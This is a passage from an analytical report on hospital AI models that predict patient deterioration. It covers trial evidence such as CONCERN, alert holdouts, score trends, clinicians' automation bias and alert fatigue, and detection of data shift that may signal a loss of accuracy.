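Hospitals can instead randomly assign each ward to have the score or not for the whole trial. Randomising wards suits a display that the whole team uses, but it yields less information than randomising the same number of patients individually, because patients on one ward share the same staff. To account for this, statisticians divide the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per ward and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards. With 823 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.01, the divisor is 9.2, so 60,893 patients provide about as much information as 6,600 independent ones.

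Those patient stays and that average ward size come from the trial of CONCERN, the most encouraging study of a deterioration model so far. The model uses how often and when nurses assess a patient, as well as what they write, because a worried nurse checks a patient more often. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) reported the trial in a preprint, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, and *Nature Medicine* published it in 2025. They randomised 74 wards and intensive care units in two US health systems. For a year at each site, half the units displayed the score and half did not. All kept their existing rules for calling for help.

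| First event | Score shown (33,024 stays) | Score hidden (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |

(A hazard ratio of 0.64 means that the risk of death at any given moment was 36% lower with the score. The analysis allowed for patients who moved between units and for similarities within each unit.)

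Both groups went through the pandemic at the same time, so the pandemic can't explain the difference between them, though it might explain the difference at St. Luke's. The rise in transfers may be part of the benefit. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* takes it as a sign of timely care, which is plausible, although some transfers may have been unnecessary.

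The transfers also complicate the count of deaths, because the table includes only deaths that were a patient's first event and leaves out those that followed a transfer. The adjusted ratios imply about 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than expected. In the Korean hospital, 47% of patients who went to intensive care after an alert died. Even if the extra transferred patients died at that high rate, about half of the reduction in deaths would remain.

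Rossetti and colleagues also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any of these events. If a red icon led doctors to discuss such an order, those patients' later deaths would be left out of the count, mainly on the units with the score. Deaths also fell by a third without a clear change in cardiac arrests, which is odd because patients without such an order normally have a resuscitation attempt before they die. The trial is good evidence that a monitoring model can save lives, but the true effect may be smaller than a third.

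One of the other results, the reduction in length of stay, has since been revised down. The preprint reported stays 11.2% shorter, although its own ratio of 0.914 implies 8.6%. Yin and colleagues cite a 2026 correction that puts the ratio at 0.96, which means stays were 4% shorter.

The rest of the randomised evidence is less encouraging. For predictive models on ordinary wards, Yin and colleagues estimate an odds ratio for death of 1.22, with an interval from 0.61 to 2.31. That range includes both a large benefit and a large harm, and they rate their confidence in the estimate as very low. The estimate excludes CONCERN, which covered both wards and intensive care, and rests on two trials. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014), alerts to a rapid response team did not reduce deaths or transfers, though stays averaged 8.4 days with the alerts and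 9.4 without. In the 2026 trial of a risk display called CoMET, clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker to beds with the display, which undid much of the randomisation.

### Withholding some alerts at random

A trial measures a model's benefit for the version, staff and patients of one period. To learn whether the model still helps in its third year, a hospital could keep an ongoing random holdout, in which the model scores a small share of patients as usual but staff never get their alerts. It is best to randomize each patient for the whole stay, because otherwise a patient whose first alert was withheld might trigger a second one that reaches staff an hour later.

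The ethical objection is that the hospital would know a patient was at high risk and tell nobody. If the alerts work, some of these patients will die as a result. Suppose alerts caused the whole fall in deaths in New Jersey, from 23.1% to 18.6%. A hospital group that withheld alerts from one high-risk patient in ten would need about 750 patients without alerts and 6,800 with them for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. About 34 of the 750 would die who could have lived. An even split would need a third as many patients in total, but about 57 patients would die who could have lived.

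One reply is that this calculation assumes the benefit that the holdout is meant to test. If the alerts do more harm than good, the patients without them are better off. Patients in a holdout also still get ordinary care. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* describes a planned London trial in which all 200 patients will wear a vital-sign monitor, but only half will be in the group with alerts. Nurses will still check everyone every four to six hours. That trial asks patients for consent, whereas ethics boards waived consent for CONCERN. A hospital can also limit the risk by always sending alerts for extreme scores and by having an independent committee stop the holdout if deaths diverge between the groups.

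These replies are convincing for a new model, or after a major update, when nobody knows whether the alerts help. They are weaker once good trials have found that the alerts reduce deaths. By then staff may also rely on the alerts and assume that a patient without one is stable, so a patient in the holdout could be worse off than if the hospital had never bought the model. Telling staff which patients have no alerts would reduce that danger, but staff might then watch those patients more closely, and the comparison would understate the alerts' benefit.

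## Whether the course of a score exposes errors and clinicians notice them

Bedside review requires clinicians to do more than wait for alerts. It can work only if earlier scores contain useful information that the latest score lacks, and if clinicians use that information to catch the model's mistakes. There is some evidence that earlier scores help predict deterioration, but much less evidence that clinicians catch wrong predictions.

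### What earlier scores add to the latest one

Scores tend to rise before patients deteriorate. In *Comparison of risk prediction scoring systems for ward patients*, Yu, Leung and colleagues (2014) compared 328 patients who deteriorated with 328 who did not, all of whom had come into two New York hospitals with an infection. They calculated nine scores for each patient over up to three days. Among those who deteriorated, the average MEWS began to rise 12 to 24 hours before the event, and the average SOFA score, which gives points for failing organs, began to rise 24 to 48 hours before. The other patients' averages did not rise.

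The average score can rise clearly even when individual scores are hard to interpret. SOFA had an AUROC of 0.78 in the last 12 hours before the event, but only 0.68 in the 12 hours before that. Half the patients deteriorated within 32 hours of admission, so the course of the score was often short.

The team also tried out a rule that used the change in SOFA:

| Rule for flagging a patient | Sensitivity | Patients without the event correctly left unflagged | Positive predictive value |
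|---|---|---|---|
| First SOFA score is 1 or more | 76% | 50% | 9% |
| Highest SOFA score is 2 or more | 74% | 66% | 12% |
| First score is 3 or more, or the score has risen | 75% | 72% | 15% |

(The last column is a calculation that assumes 6% of patients deteriorate, roughly what 328 is of the 5,188 patients with an infection.)

Using the change in score reduces false alarms a little. But Yu and colleagues chose the cut-offs that worked best on these same patients, so the rule would probably do worse on new patients.

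*The value of vital sign trends for detecting clinical deterioration* (Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson, 2016) gives firmer support from a much larger sample of 269,999 admissions to five hospitals. A model with only the current vital signs had an AUROC of 0.74, and adding trends raised it to 0.78. On average, adding the slope over several readings raised the AUROC most (by 0.013), followed by the lowest value so far (0.012). Adding the change from the previous reading made predictions slightly worse.

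Chance variation probably explains that last result. Suppose a patient's breathing rate at successive checks is 16, 19, 17, 20, 19 and 22. The rate is rising by about one breath per check, but a nurse who compares only the latest two readings would see an improvement at the third check and again at the fifth.

Wong, Taljaard and colleagues (2011), in *Does adding risk-trends to survival models improve in-hospital mortality predictions?*, found almost no benefit. Their model, built at The Ottawa Hospital, updated each patient's risk of dying once a day. The team calculated five measures of trend from these scores. Three were associated with death after adjusting for everything already in the model: the change since the day before, the change since the current rise or fall began, and the number of days that rise or fall had lasted. Yet adding all three raised the AUROC only from 0.879 to 0.880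 in the 53,265 stays held out for testing. In those stays, 2,640 patients died; the model predicted 2,692 deaths with the trends and 2,704 without them. With this many stays, even a weak association can be statistically significant.

These results are compatible if a trend helps mainly when a model makes little use of the past. In the 2016 study, the starting model used only the current vital signs, so any history added information. eCARTv5 already uses highs and lows from the past 24 hours. The Ottawa model mostly used the latest values, but these included whether the patient was in intensive care, the last important procedure and the time since then, which reveal a good deal about the preceding days. It was also already accurate, and most stays were short and uneventful, which is how Wong and colleagues explain their result. Looking back over recent scores may therefore help a nurse who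 adds up NEWS on paper more than one who uses eCARTv5. *Trends in the national early warning score are associated with subsequent mortality*, a study of 11,331 ward patients, supports the use of NEWS trends, though it cites a systematic review that found little high-quality evidence on trends.

### A worsening patient and a wrong score

These studies all tested whether a trend predicts death or deterioration, but none tested whether it reveals an error in the model, as a safety check must.

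Suppose two patients' scores rise identically from 20 to 60 overnight. One patient is bleeding, while the other is fine but the laboratory filed someone else's results under their name. Every measure of trend would flag both rises as danger signs. Other errors leave the curve smooth. If a model's data don't show that a patient is on extra oxygen, for example, the score may be too low throughout.

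A direct test would match each score that reviewers had judged wrong with a correct score of the same size from another patient. Researchers could then check whether jumps, flips or slopes distinguish the wrong scores from the correct ones. In the CAREBench comparison, the steadiest curves did not come from the most accurate models, but that finding is about differences between models, so it doesn't answer this question.

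The Ottawa data also show how easily a clinician could misread changes in a score. On the second day, 70% of patients had a higher score than on the first, although only 5% of stays ended in death. Every patient's score changed every day, even without new information, because the formula included the time since admission. Clinicians need to know whether their model includes such a term, because a change without new data is suspicious only if it doesn't.

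Patients whose scores had fallen a long way had a higher risk of death than the model would otherwise have predicted. Wong and colleagues suggest this is because the sickest patients start with the highest scores and so have the furthest to fall.

### When a score repeats the clinician's suspicion

A rising score may also reflect something clinicians already believe. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 laboratory tests in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether the record contained an order for the test was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later. In 118 of the 174 tests compared, the test's timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test) predicted survival better than its result did.

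Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they think a patient is sick, so the timing of a test can indicate risk even when the result is normal. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived. Among those tested at 4 p.m., survival was 93.0% for patients with an abnormally low count and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high one.

The study included outpatients, and tests done early in the day are more likely to come from inpatients. Agniel and colleagues found that the setting explained only part of the effect of the hour. The study also measured three-year survival rather than deterioration by the next day, so the size of the effect on a ward could be quite different. The general pattern is still well supported. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that patients whom anaesthetists had rated as severely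 ill had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients.

A clinician's worry can indirectly raise a monitoring model's score. For example, a nurse thinks a patient looks grey and tells the doctor, who orders a lactate test at 3 a.m. Until then, the model has assumed a normal lactate, as the Wigan model does for tests that most patients lack. The result is high, so the score rises. The doctor may take the rise as a second opinion, but the model had the result only because the doctor was already worried. Some models, such as CONCERN, go further and use how often nurses check a patient as an input.

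The rise in SOFA in New York may partly have the same cause. Yu and colleagues also assumed that missing laboratory values were normal, and only 30% of their patients had a blood gas test. When doctors order more tests for a patient who worries them, the score has more chances to rise.

The score can still be useful, because a nurse's worry is good evidence and other staff may not know about it. But a score that agrees with the clinician is weaker confirmation than it appears. The situation is more dangerous when nobody worries about a patient, because nobody orders tests and the score may stay low for lack of new information. The course of the score is therefore least informative about the patient whom everyone has missed. The Epic Sepsis Model's poor results on predictions made before clinicians had begun to act are consistent with this.

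Developers can measure how much a model depends on clinicians' suspicion by training a second model on the times and types of tests, but not the results, and comparing its accuracy with that of the full model. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a 2026 paper, lists tests ordered on suspicion as a source of bias and measures how much the pattern of testing contributes to its predictions. Hospitals could ask vendors for the same measurement.

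### Whether clinicians reject wrong advice

In *Nurses’ experiences with continuous vital sign monitoring on the general surgical ward*, some nurses felt able to judge a trend in vital signs, while others did not know what a normal trend looks like. Missing measurements and irregular readings that stayed within the limits confused them. A risk score combines many such measurements, so its course is probably no easier to read.

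Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, test more directly whether clinicians reject wrong advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The cases included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, so the clinicians could check the AI's prediction against other evidence. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%.

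| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 |
| Standard AI with an explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with an explanation | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a plainly biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its explanation was a coloured map on the X-ray that highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, though the effect could plausibly range from a slight further loss to a gain of 7 points.

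Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy almost four times as much as standard ones raised it. If these effects held in practice, an AI without explanations would lower accuracy overall once more than about one in five of its predictions were biased.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

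| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap overstates the harm because it also includes the help that radiologists got from correct suggestions. Still, the order of events resembles what happens when a data feed breaks on a ward where the model has been reliable for months and staff have good reason to trust it.

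Warning clinicians that an AI system is unreliable may not stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays did so even after such a warning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, describes a simulation in which wrong advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI. It adds that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. This is a concern for monitoring models, whose predictions nobody can verify at the bedside.

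AI can also change how sure clinicians feel without changing their decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reread mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trusting the AI more than their first judgment. Confidence rose similarly in the AICare test.

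These experiments used images and written cases, and none showed clinicians a score changing over several days. A nurse on a ward can go back to the patient and repeat a measurement, which should help. But the nurse has other patients and much less time per decision than a study participant.

A hospital could measure how its own staff respond to AI results. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. Average accuracy can hide both kinds of change. In one experiment the review describes, 20 ultrasound operators were right about biopsies 69.8% of the time before seeing the AI's result and 69.2% after. That could mean the AI changed few decisions, or that it corrected about as many as it made wrong.

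Nurses could rate their worry about a patient before they see a monitoring model's score. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends a similar first assessment without the AI, along with training exercises that include deliberately wrong recommendations. Such exercises would be a safer way to find out whether anyone notices errors than waiting for a real fault.

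### False alarms and silence

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found both automation bias and the often-reported tendency of staff to ignore alerts, although the two seem to conflict. Ten studies described clinicians relying too much on AI or favouring it unduly. Others described clinicians who dismissed alerts, or whose trust collapsed after they saw errors, even when the system was performing within expected limits.

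The same nurse can both dismiss alerts and be reassured by low scores, and the figures for eCART at Yale help to explain why. At the high-risk threshold, 73% of flagged patients did not deteriorate, so a nurse who dismissed every alert would be right about nearly three patients in four. Only 1.3% of patients who never reached the threshold deteriorated, so a nurse who was reassured by every low score would almost always be right. Both habits would seem to work on most shifts, but together they would miss every patient who deteriorated, unless something other than the score raised concern.

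In the first habit, called alert fatigue, staff respond less to alerts because so many are false. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, told the Associated Press in *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* that false alarms made it hard "to even tell when it's accurate and when it's not". The magazine of the nurses' union National Nurses United lists her as a member of a joint nursing practice commission, so she is not a neutral witness.

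The University of California, which runs the hospital, has published a more favourable account from a nurse, who values a sepsis model because it helps to "weed out" patients who are not seriously at risk. As the employer, the university also has an interest in what it publishes. If the nurse is right, the model saves staff a lot of unnecessary work, but this use depends on low scores being correct, and staff are less likely to check low scores.

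Surveys suggest that the problem is common, but they don't measure how many correct alerts nurses miss. In a poll of 202 nurses by Black Book Research, a market research firm, 49% said they used workarounds to reduce alerts and only 38% felt safe overriding AI, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. The poll also covered staffing and documentation tools, so these answers are not specifically about monitoring models.

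### What nurses say about noticing errors

In November 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published a longer set of accounts, *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026). Wells and Park argue that hospitals expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. The report opens with a fictional nurse, based on real experiences, who spends part of a night shift looking for mistakes in AI-written summaries and orders.

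El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) describes a study that held eight discussion groups with 16 nurses from six states, followed by a workshop with about 60. All belonged to National Nurses United, which has campaigned against the way hospitals use AI. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how common these experiences are. The hospital company HCA, whose scheduling software the nurses criticised, replied that 16 union members were not a reasonable basis for judging it. That objection is fair for any estimate of frequency, but even one account can identify a problem worth checking.

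The report offers little direct evidence about risk scores because it looks most closely at scheduling, charting and a camera system that measures heart and breathing rates, and none of the nurses interviewed had used the camera system. An earlier survey by the same union, National Nurses United, is more relevant. In *Risky Business*, about two-thirds of nurses said that computer-generated ratings of how much care patients needed did not match their own assessments. These nurses noticed disagreements, but the survey cannot show whether the nurse or the computer was right.

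Advisory Board (2024) reports that 40% of nurses in workplaces with automated predictions of patients' outcomes or needs could not change a score to reflect their own judgment. If the software also has nowhere to record a disagreement, the hospital cannot later check whether the nurse or the score was right.

In the AI Now report, a Nevada nurse identified by the pseudonym Alex said that a remote monitoring system had replaced the staff at his hospital who sat with patients at risk of falling. A single worker, whom he believed to be in Oregon, watched patients in five facilities, though he did not know how many. A remote observer might see a fall sooner than a busy ward nurse would, but is not close enough to take a patient's pulse to check a doubtful reading.

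## Whether a change in the data foretells a loss of accuracy

When nobody at the bedside can check a doubtful score, a hospital may have to rely on engineers who watch the data. Tests for data shift are fast because they need no outcome labels, but they protect patients only if shifts and losses of accuracy tend to happen together. Engineers will come to ignore the warnings if most shifts are harmless, much as nurses ignore alerts. And if accuracy often falls without a shift, the hospital will wrongly assume that the scores are still accurate because it has seen no warning.

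### Two groups of patients

Suppose a hospital has younger patients with a 2% risk of deterioration and older patients with a 10% risk. Its monitoring model predicts exactly these risks, and staff get an alert for every older patient. The table shows 1,000 patients before any change and after each of two separate changes.

| | Older patients | Events predicted | Events that occur | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
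| At the start | 250 | 40 | 40 | 0.695 |
| More older patients arrive | 400 | 52 | 52 | 0.695 |
| A new treatment cuts older patients' risk to 4% | 250 | 40 | 25 | 0.577 |

When the share of older patients rises from 25% to 40%, a test for data shift gives a warning, even though the model is as accurate as before. After the new treatment, the patients look the same as at the start and get the same scores, so comparing inputs or outputs shows no change. But the model now predicts 40 events when only 25 occur, and 1 alert in 25 is correct, down from 1 in 10.

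Guan and colleagues call a change in the mix of patients covariate shift, and a change in risk among patients with the same measurements concept shift. Vaccination against COVID-19 is a likely case of concept shift. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that learned to predict deaths using data from unvaccinated patients and would overestimate the risk once most people had the vaccine. If vaccination is not among the model's inputs, the error may show only in patients' outcomes.

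The steady AUROC in the example depends on the numbers chosen. If the share of older patients rose to 60%, the AUROC would drop to 0.651, although every predicted risk would still be right. More pairs of patients would have the same score, and the model can't rank those pairs. A hospital that charts only AUROC would see a loss that wouldn't appear on a calibration chart.

### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

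During the first wave of the pandemic, sepsis alerts surged at 24 US hospitals. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis model, as Finlayson and colleagues (2021) report in *The clinician and dataset shift in artificial intelligence*. The usual explanation for such a shutdown, given in *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, is that a widely used sepsis system could not adapt to changing patient demographics.

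That may be right, but a surge in alerts doesn't prove it. Severe COVID-19 causes fever, fast breathing and low oxygen, which are also signs of sepsis, so some of the patients who set off the extra alerts were presumably in real danger. The alert rate also depends on the number of patients, and people with other illnesses stayed away from hospitals. If 350 of the 750 younger patients in the example stayed at home, the model would still send 250 alerts, but for 650 patients instead of 1,000. The rate would rise from 25 to 38 alerts per 100 patients with no extra alerts and no loss of accuracy. A rise in the total number of alerts needs another explanation, such as sicker patients or a model that wrongly flags the new disease as sepsis.

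The Michigan model was also weak before the pandemic. The validation study that found an AUROC of 0.63 there used hospital stays from before November 2019. Switching the model off may still have been sensible, because staff in a pandemic have little time for extra alerts and finding out how many were right would have taken weeks.

### A model that kept its ranking

Another model at the same hospital ranked patients by risk almost as well the following year as it had before. It predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that patients often catch in hospital. The model scored inpatients every day in silent running from July 2020 to June 2021, and *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared its accuracy over that period with that of the year before.

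Researchers usually test a model on a research database, which receives records days late, so a live model gets its data through a separate set of queries, the live pipeline. A gap between past and live accuracy can therefore come from changes in patients and care or from the change of pipeline. To separate the two, Ötles and colleagues waited until the live year was over, extracted the same patients' records from the research database and ran the model again. The gap then splits into two parts:

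past year − live year = (past year − live year from database) + (live year from database − live year)

They did this for the AUROC and for the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none). A lower score is better.

| Measure | Past year, from database | Live year, from database | Live year, as it ran | Loss due to time | Loss due to pipeline |
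|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 | −0.005 | 0.016 |
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 | 0.023 | 0.003 |

(A negative loss is a gain.)

The paper's abstract attributes the gap mainly to the pipeline, but that is true only of the AUROC, since time accounts for almost all of the loss in Brier score. The loss in AUROC is uncertain because only 157 patients in the past year and 188 in the live year had the infection, and the 95% interval for the whole AUROC gap runs from a gain of 0.033 to a loss of 0.056.

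The Brier scores are strangely high for such a rare event. A program that gave every patient a risk of 0.6% would have scored about 0.006. Ötles and colleagues call the calibration fair, but they used each patient's highest risk score of the stay, which exaggerates the risk, so nobody should read these risk scores as probabilities. With so few infections, the Brier score mostly reflects how high the risk scores are, so its rise means that patients were getting higher risk scores than the year before. As a result, positive predictive value at the same alert threshold fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, even though infections had become slightly more common.

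The team also tested whether each of the model's 8,070 inputs differed between the two years, using the database for both, and found that 116 did. Many of these concerned medications or the patient's location, and the hospital had opened new units for COVID-19. The changes were a good reason to check the alert threshold, but the model's ranking had not suffered.

The usual shift test would probably have missed the pipeline's faults, because comparing this month's live data with last month's can't reveal a fault that is the same in both. Ötles and colleagues found the faults by comparing live data with later database records of the same patients. The two versions differed at least once for 77% of the inputs, but they differed on more than 1% of patient-days for only 20%. The number of differences was not a reliable measure of how much a fault affected accuracy, so the team replaced live values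 with database values for one group of inputs at a time, using data from the first half of the live year. Correcting the patients' past medications raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, while correcting their vital signs lowered it slightly, to 0.766.

Engineers can fix some of these faults, such as location codes that the two pipelines translated differently. Others arise because the record keeps changing. Doctors often cancel or alter a medication order after entering it, so the team switched to records of the drugs that nurses had given. Although the average loss was small, some errors were large. In 46 stays, the patient's highest live score differed from the database score by more than 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, and 41 of those stays included many days when the pipeline had failed to run.

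### X-rays before and during the pandemic

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a shift that any radiologist could see. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, and a model for detecting 14 findings such as pneumonia. To test for a shift, they took 500 images from each of two 30-day periods with a month between them. They then compared the two samples using a compressed description of the images together with the model's outputs.

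The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay. The model's AUROC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking accuracy is a poor way to detect a shift in the data. A hospital has more reason to ask whether a detected shift predicts a loss of accuracy. For that purpose, the result counts against the test, because it detected a shift that did not visibly reduce average accuracy.

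The model may still have been harmed, though. The outcome labels came from a program that reads radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have changed how radiologists wrote them. The model also had no category for the new disease, so it could stay accurate on the old findings while being no help with the patients who mattered most. Averages can also hide changes in single findings. When the team altered the mix of patients from two hospital sites, the average measures moved by less than 3%, but the figures for single findings moved more.

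The alarm was also more sensitive to some changes than to others. In tests with 4,000 images in each sample, it detected a change when the team replaced 5% of one sample with patients aged 18 to 35, but the team had to replace 30% before it detected extra patients aged 65 or over. Part of the reason may be that young patients made up only 6% of the total, so adding 5% nearly doubled their share, whereas older patients already made up 62%. Kore and colleagues considered this explanation but found that it failed for inpatients and outpatients, because the alarm detected smaller increases in inpatients, who were common, than in outpatients, who were not. The number of images also mattered. With 500 images, the alarm never detected an increase in male patients, even a large one, and with 4,000 it needed an increase of 40%. A small hospital might need months to collect that many X-rays.

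### Shifts that came with a loss

Some shifts clearly accompany a loss of accuracy, especially when equipment or software changes. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance*, cite a study of intensive care patients in which the AUROC of models that predict death fell suddenly when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Its AUROC fell, and a shift test gave a warning, when the researchers introduced images from another manufacturer's machines or from patients of a different age. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, describe a breast-screening case in which a software update to the X-ray equipment tripled the share of women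 recalled for more tests, although the AI itself had not been changed.

The largest study of this kind on hospital records tested a model that is closer to a monitoring model. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto-area hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Their model predicts once a day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They ran it on past records as if it were live and tested for shifts in its outputs.

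Not every change in the data set off the test. The outputs did not shift when two hospitals replaced their troponin test with a more sensitive one in 2015, though such a change seems likely to affect a model. At another hospital, the outputs shifted when doctors ordered fewer tests of BNP, a marker of heart failure, and again when they ordered fewer of D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. The paper is inconsistent about which of these came first. AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system with the BNP shift, and by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases with the D-dimer shift.

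Moving the model from community hospitals to academic ones also produced a shift, but the reverse move did not. The AUROC fell by 0.05 among patients aged 65 or over and rose by 0.07 among younger patients, although a second measure of accuracy fell in both groups.

These results support shift alarms more than the X-ray study does, but the losses in single groups of patients are less certain than they look. The paper's error margins come from training the model five times with different random starting points, so they don't measure how much a figure might change with other patients. Some large falls are also likely to occur by chance among many diagnostic groups.

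Subasri and colleagues also used the alarm to decide when to update the model. They report that this worked better than updating on a fixed schedule, and that during the pandemic the updated model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than that of a model left unchanged. That figure is hard to believe, because even if the updated model had ranked patients perfectly, the unchanged one would have scored only 0.56, whereas the same kind of model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups. Updating may have helped, but a hospital shouldn't plan on a gain that large. Updating also requires outcome labels, so although the alarm can give an early warning without them, the update has to wait until they are available. The researchers note that longer training made the model forget what it had learned.

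### Alarms compared with measured losses

Researchers in the studies so far had few shifts to compare. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) created 30 by altering 2,000 chest X-rays in ten ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them, at three strengths each. The diagnoses stayed the same, so the team could measure how much each alteration reduced the accuracy of two publicly available models.

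One of their alarms monitored the models' internal description of each image, a list of 1,024 numbers that the team condensed to 64. It gave a warning for 97% of the combinations of model and alteration. Another alarm monitored five of each model's outputs and gave a warning for 52% of them. On unaltered images, both alarms gave false warnings in 3% to 7% of tests.

The team then showed that the more sensitive alarm could go off when nothing had happened to the predictions. The last step in these models is a weighted sum,

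z = Wh + b,

where h is the internal description, W holds the weights, b is a set of constants and z is the output before conversion to a probability. If an output were simply the sum of two internal numbers, adding 1 to one of them and subtracting 1 from the other would change the description but not the output. Badea and colleagues calculated changes of this kind, written δ, for which Wδ = 0. It follows that W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b. In all six tests with such changes, the alarm on the internal description went off, while the alarm on the outputs stayed quiet. The outputs themselves were the same to about 13 decimal places.

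The team also tested how well each signal predicted the size of a loss, compared with a simple guess, the average loss caused by the other kinds of alteration. For the Brier score, the average change in the predicted probabilities did best, with less than half the error of the guess. This is partly to be expected, because the Brier score is itself calculated from those probabilities. The signals from the internal description did no better than the guess. For the AUROC, one of the signals from the internal description had 43% less error than the guess, while the change in probabilities had 63% more.

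Both models scored below the team's minimum AUROC of 0.75, and the team decided to keep them only after seeing the figures. Two further models that scored above 0.75 gave the same result on the harmless changes, so poor models are unlikely to be the cause. A bigger limitation for hospitals is that the study altered only the images, not how an image relates to disease. It therefore did not test a case like the new treatment in the two-group example, where an alarm on outputs would fail completely.

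### Deciding that a shift matters

A hospital can't decide what to do from the p-value or distance that a shift test gives. Rotalinti and colleagues propose judging a shift by its speed, size, cause and likely harm. Their proposal is based on the views of regulators, clinicians, data scientists and company representatives convened by Britain's medicines and devices regulator. Crossing a warning threshold would prompt closer attention, and crossing a higher one would prompt action.

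Rotalinti and colleagues use "speed" to distinguish a change over days or weeks from one over five to ten years. A sudden, large shift in a model that helps decide whom to treat first might justify immediately suspending it, while a slow, small one could wait for the next planned recalibration. They give no numbers for the thresholds, because a tolerable level of error depends on what the model is for. That is reasonable, but it means each hospital has to set its own thresholds, which is the hardest part of the decision.

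Size can mean the fall in AUROC, the rise in calibration error or the number of patients whose care would change. The number of patients is the easiest for clinicians to judge, and engineers can often estimate it before outcomes are known. In the two-group example, an increase in older patients puts an extra 150 patients in every 1,000 over the alert threshold. Nurses may need help with the extra alerts, even though the model needs no repair. However, this count could not be used to detect the effect of the new treatment, because the same 250 patients would still get alerts.

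To find the cause, the group suggests checking first whether accuracy has fallen, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and finally whether the hospital now defines or records the outcome differently. This order makes sense for a model already under suspicion, but the first check requires outcome labels, and shift tests appeal most to hospitals that don't have them. Such a hospital could use the shift alarm to decide when to pay for a chart review.

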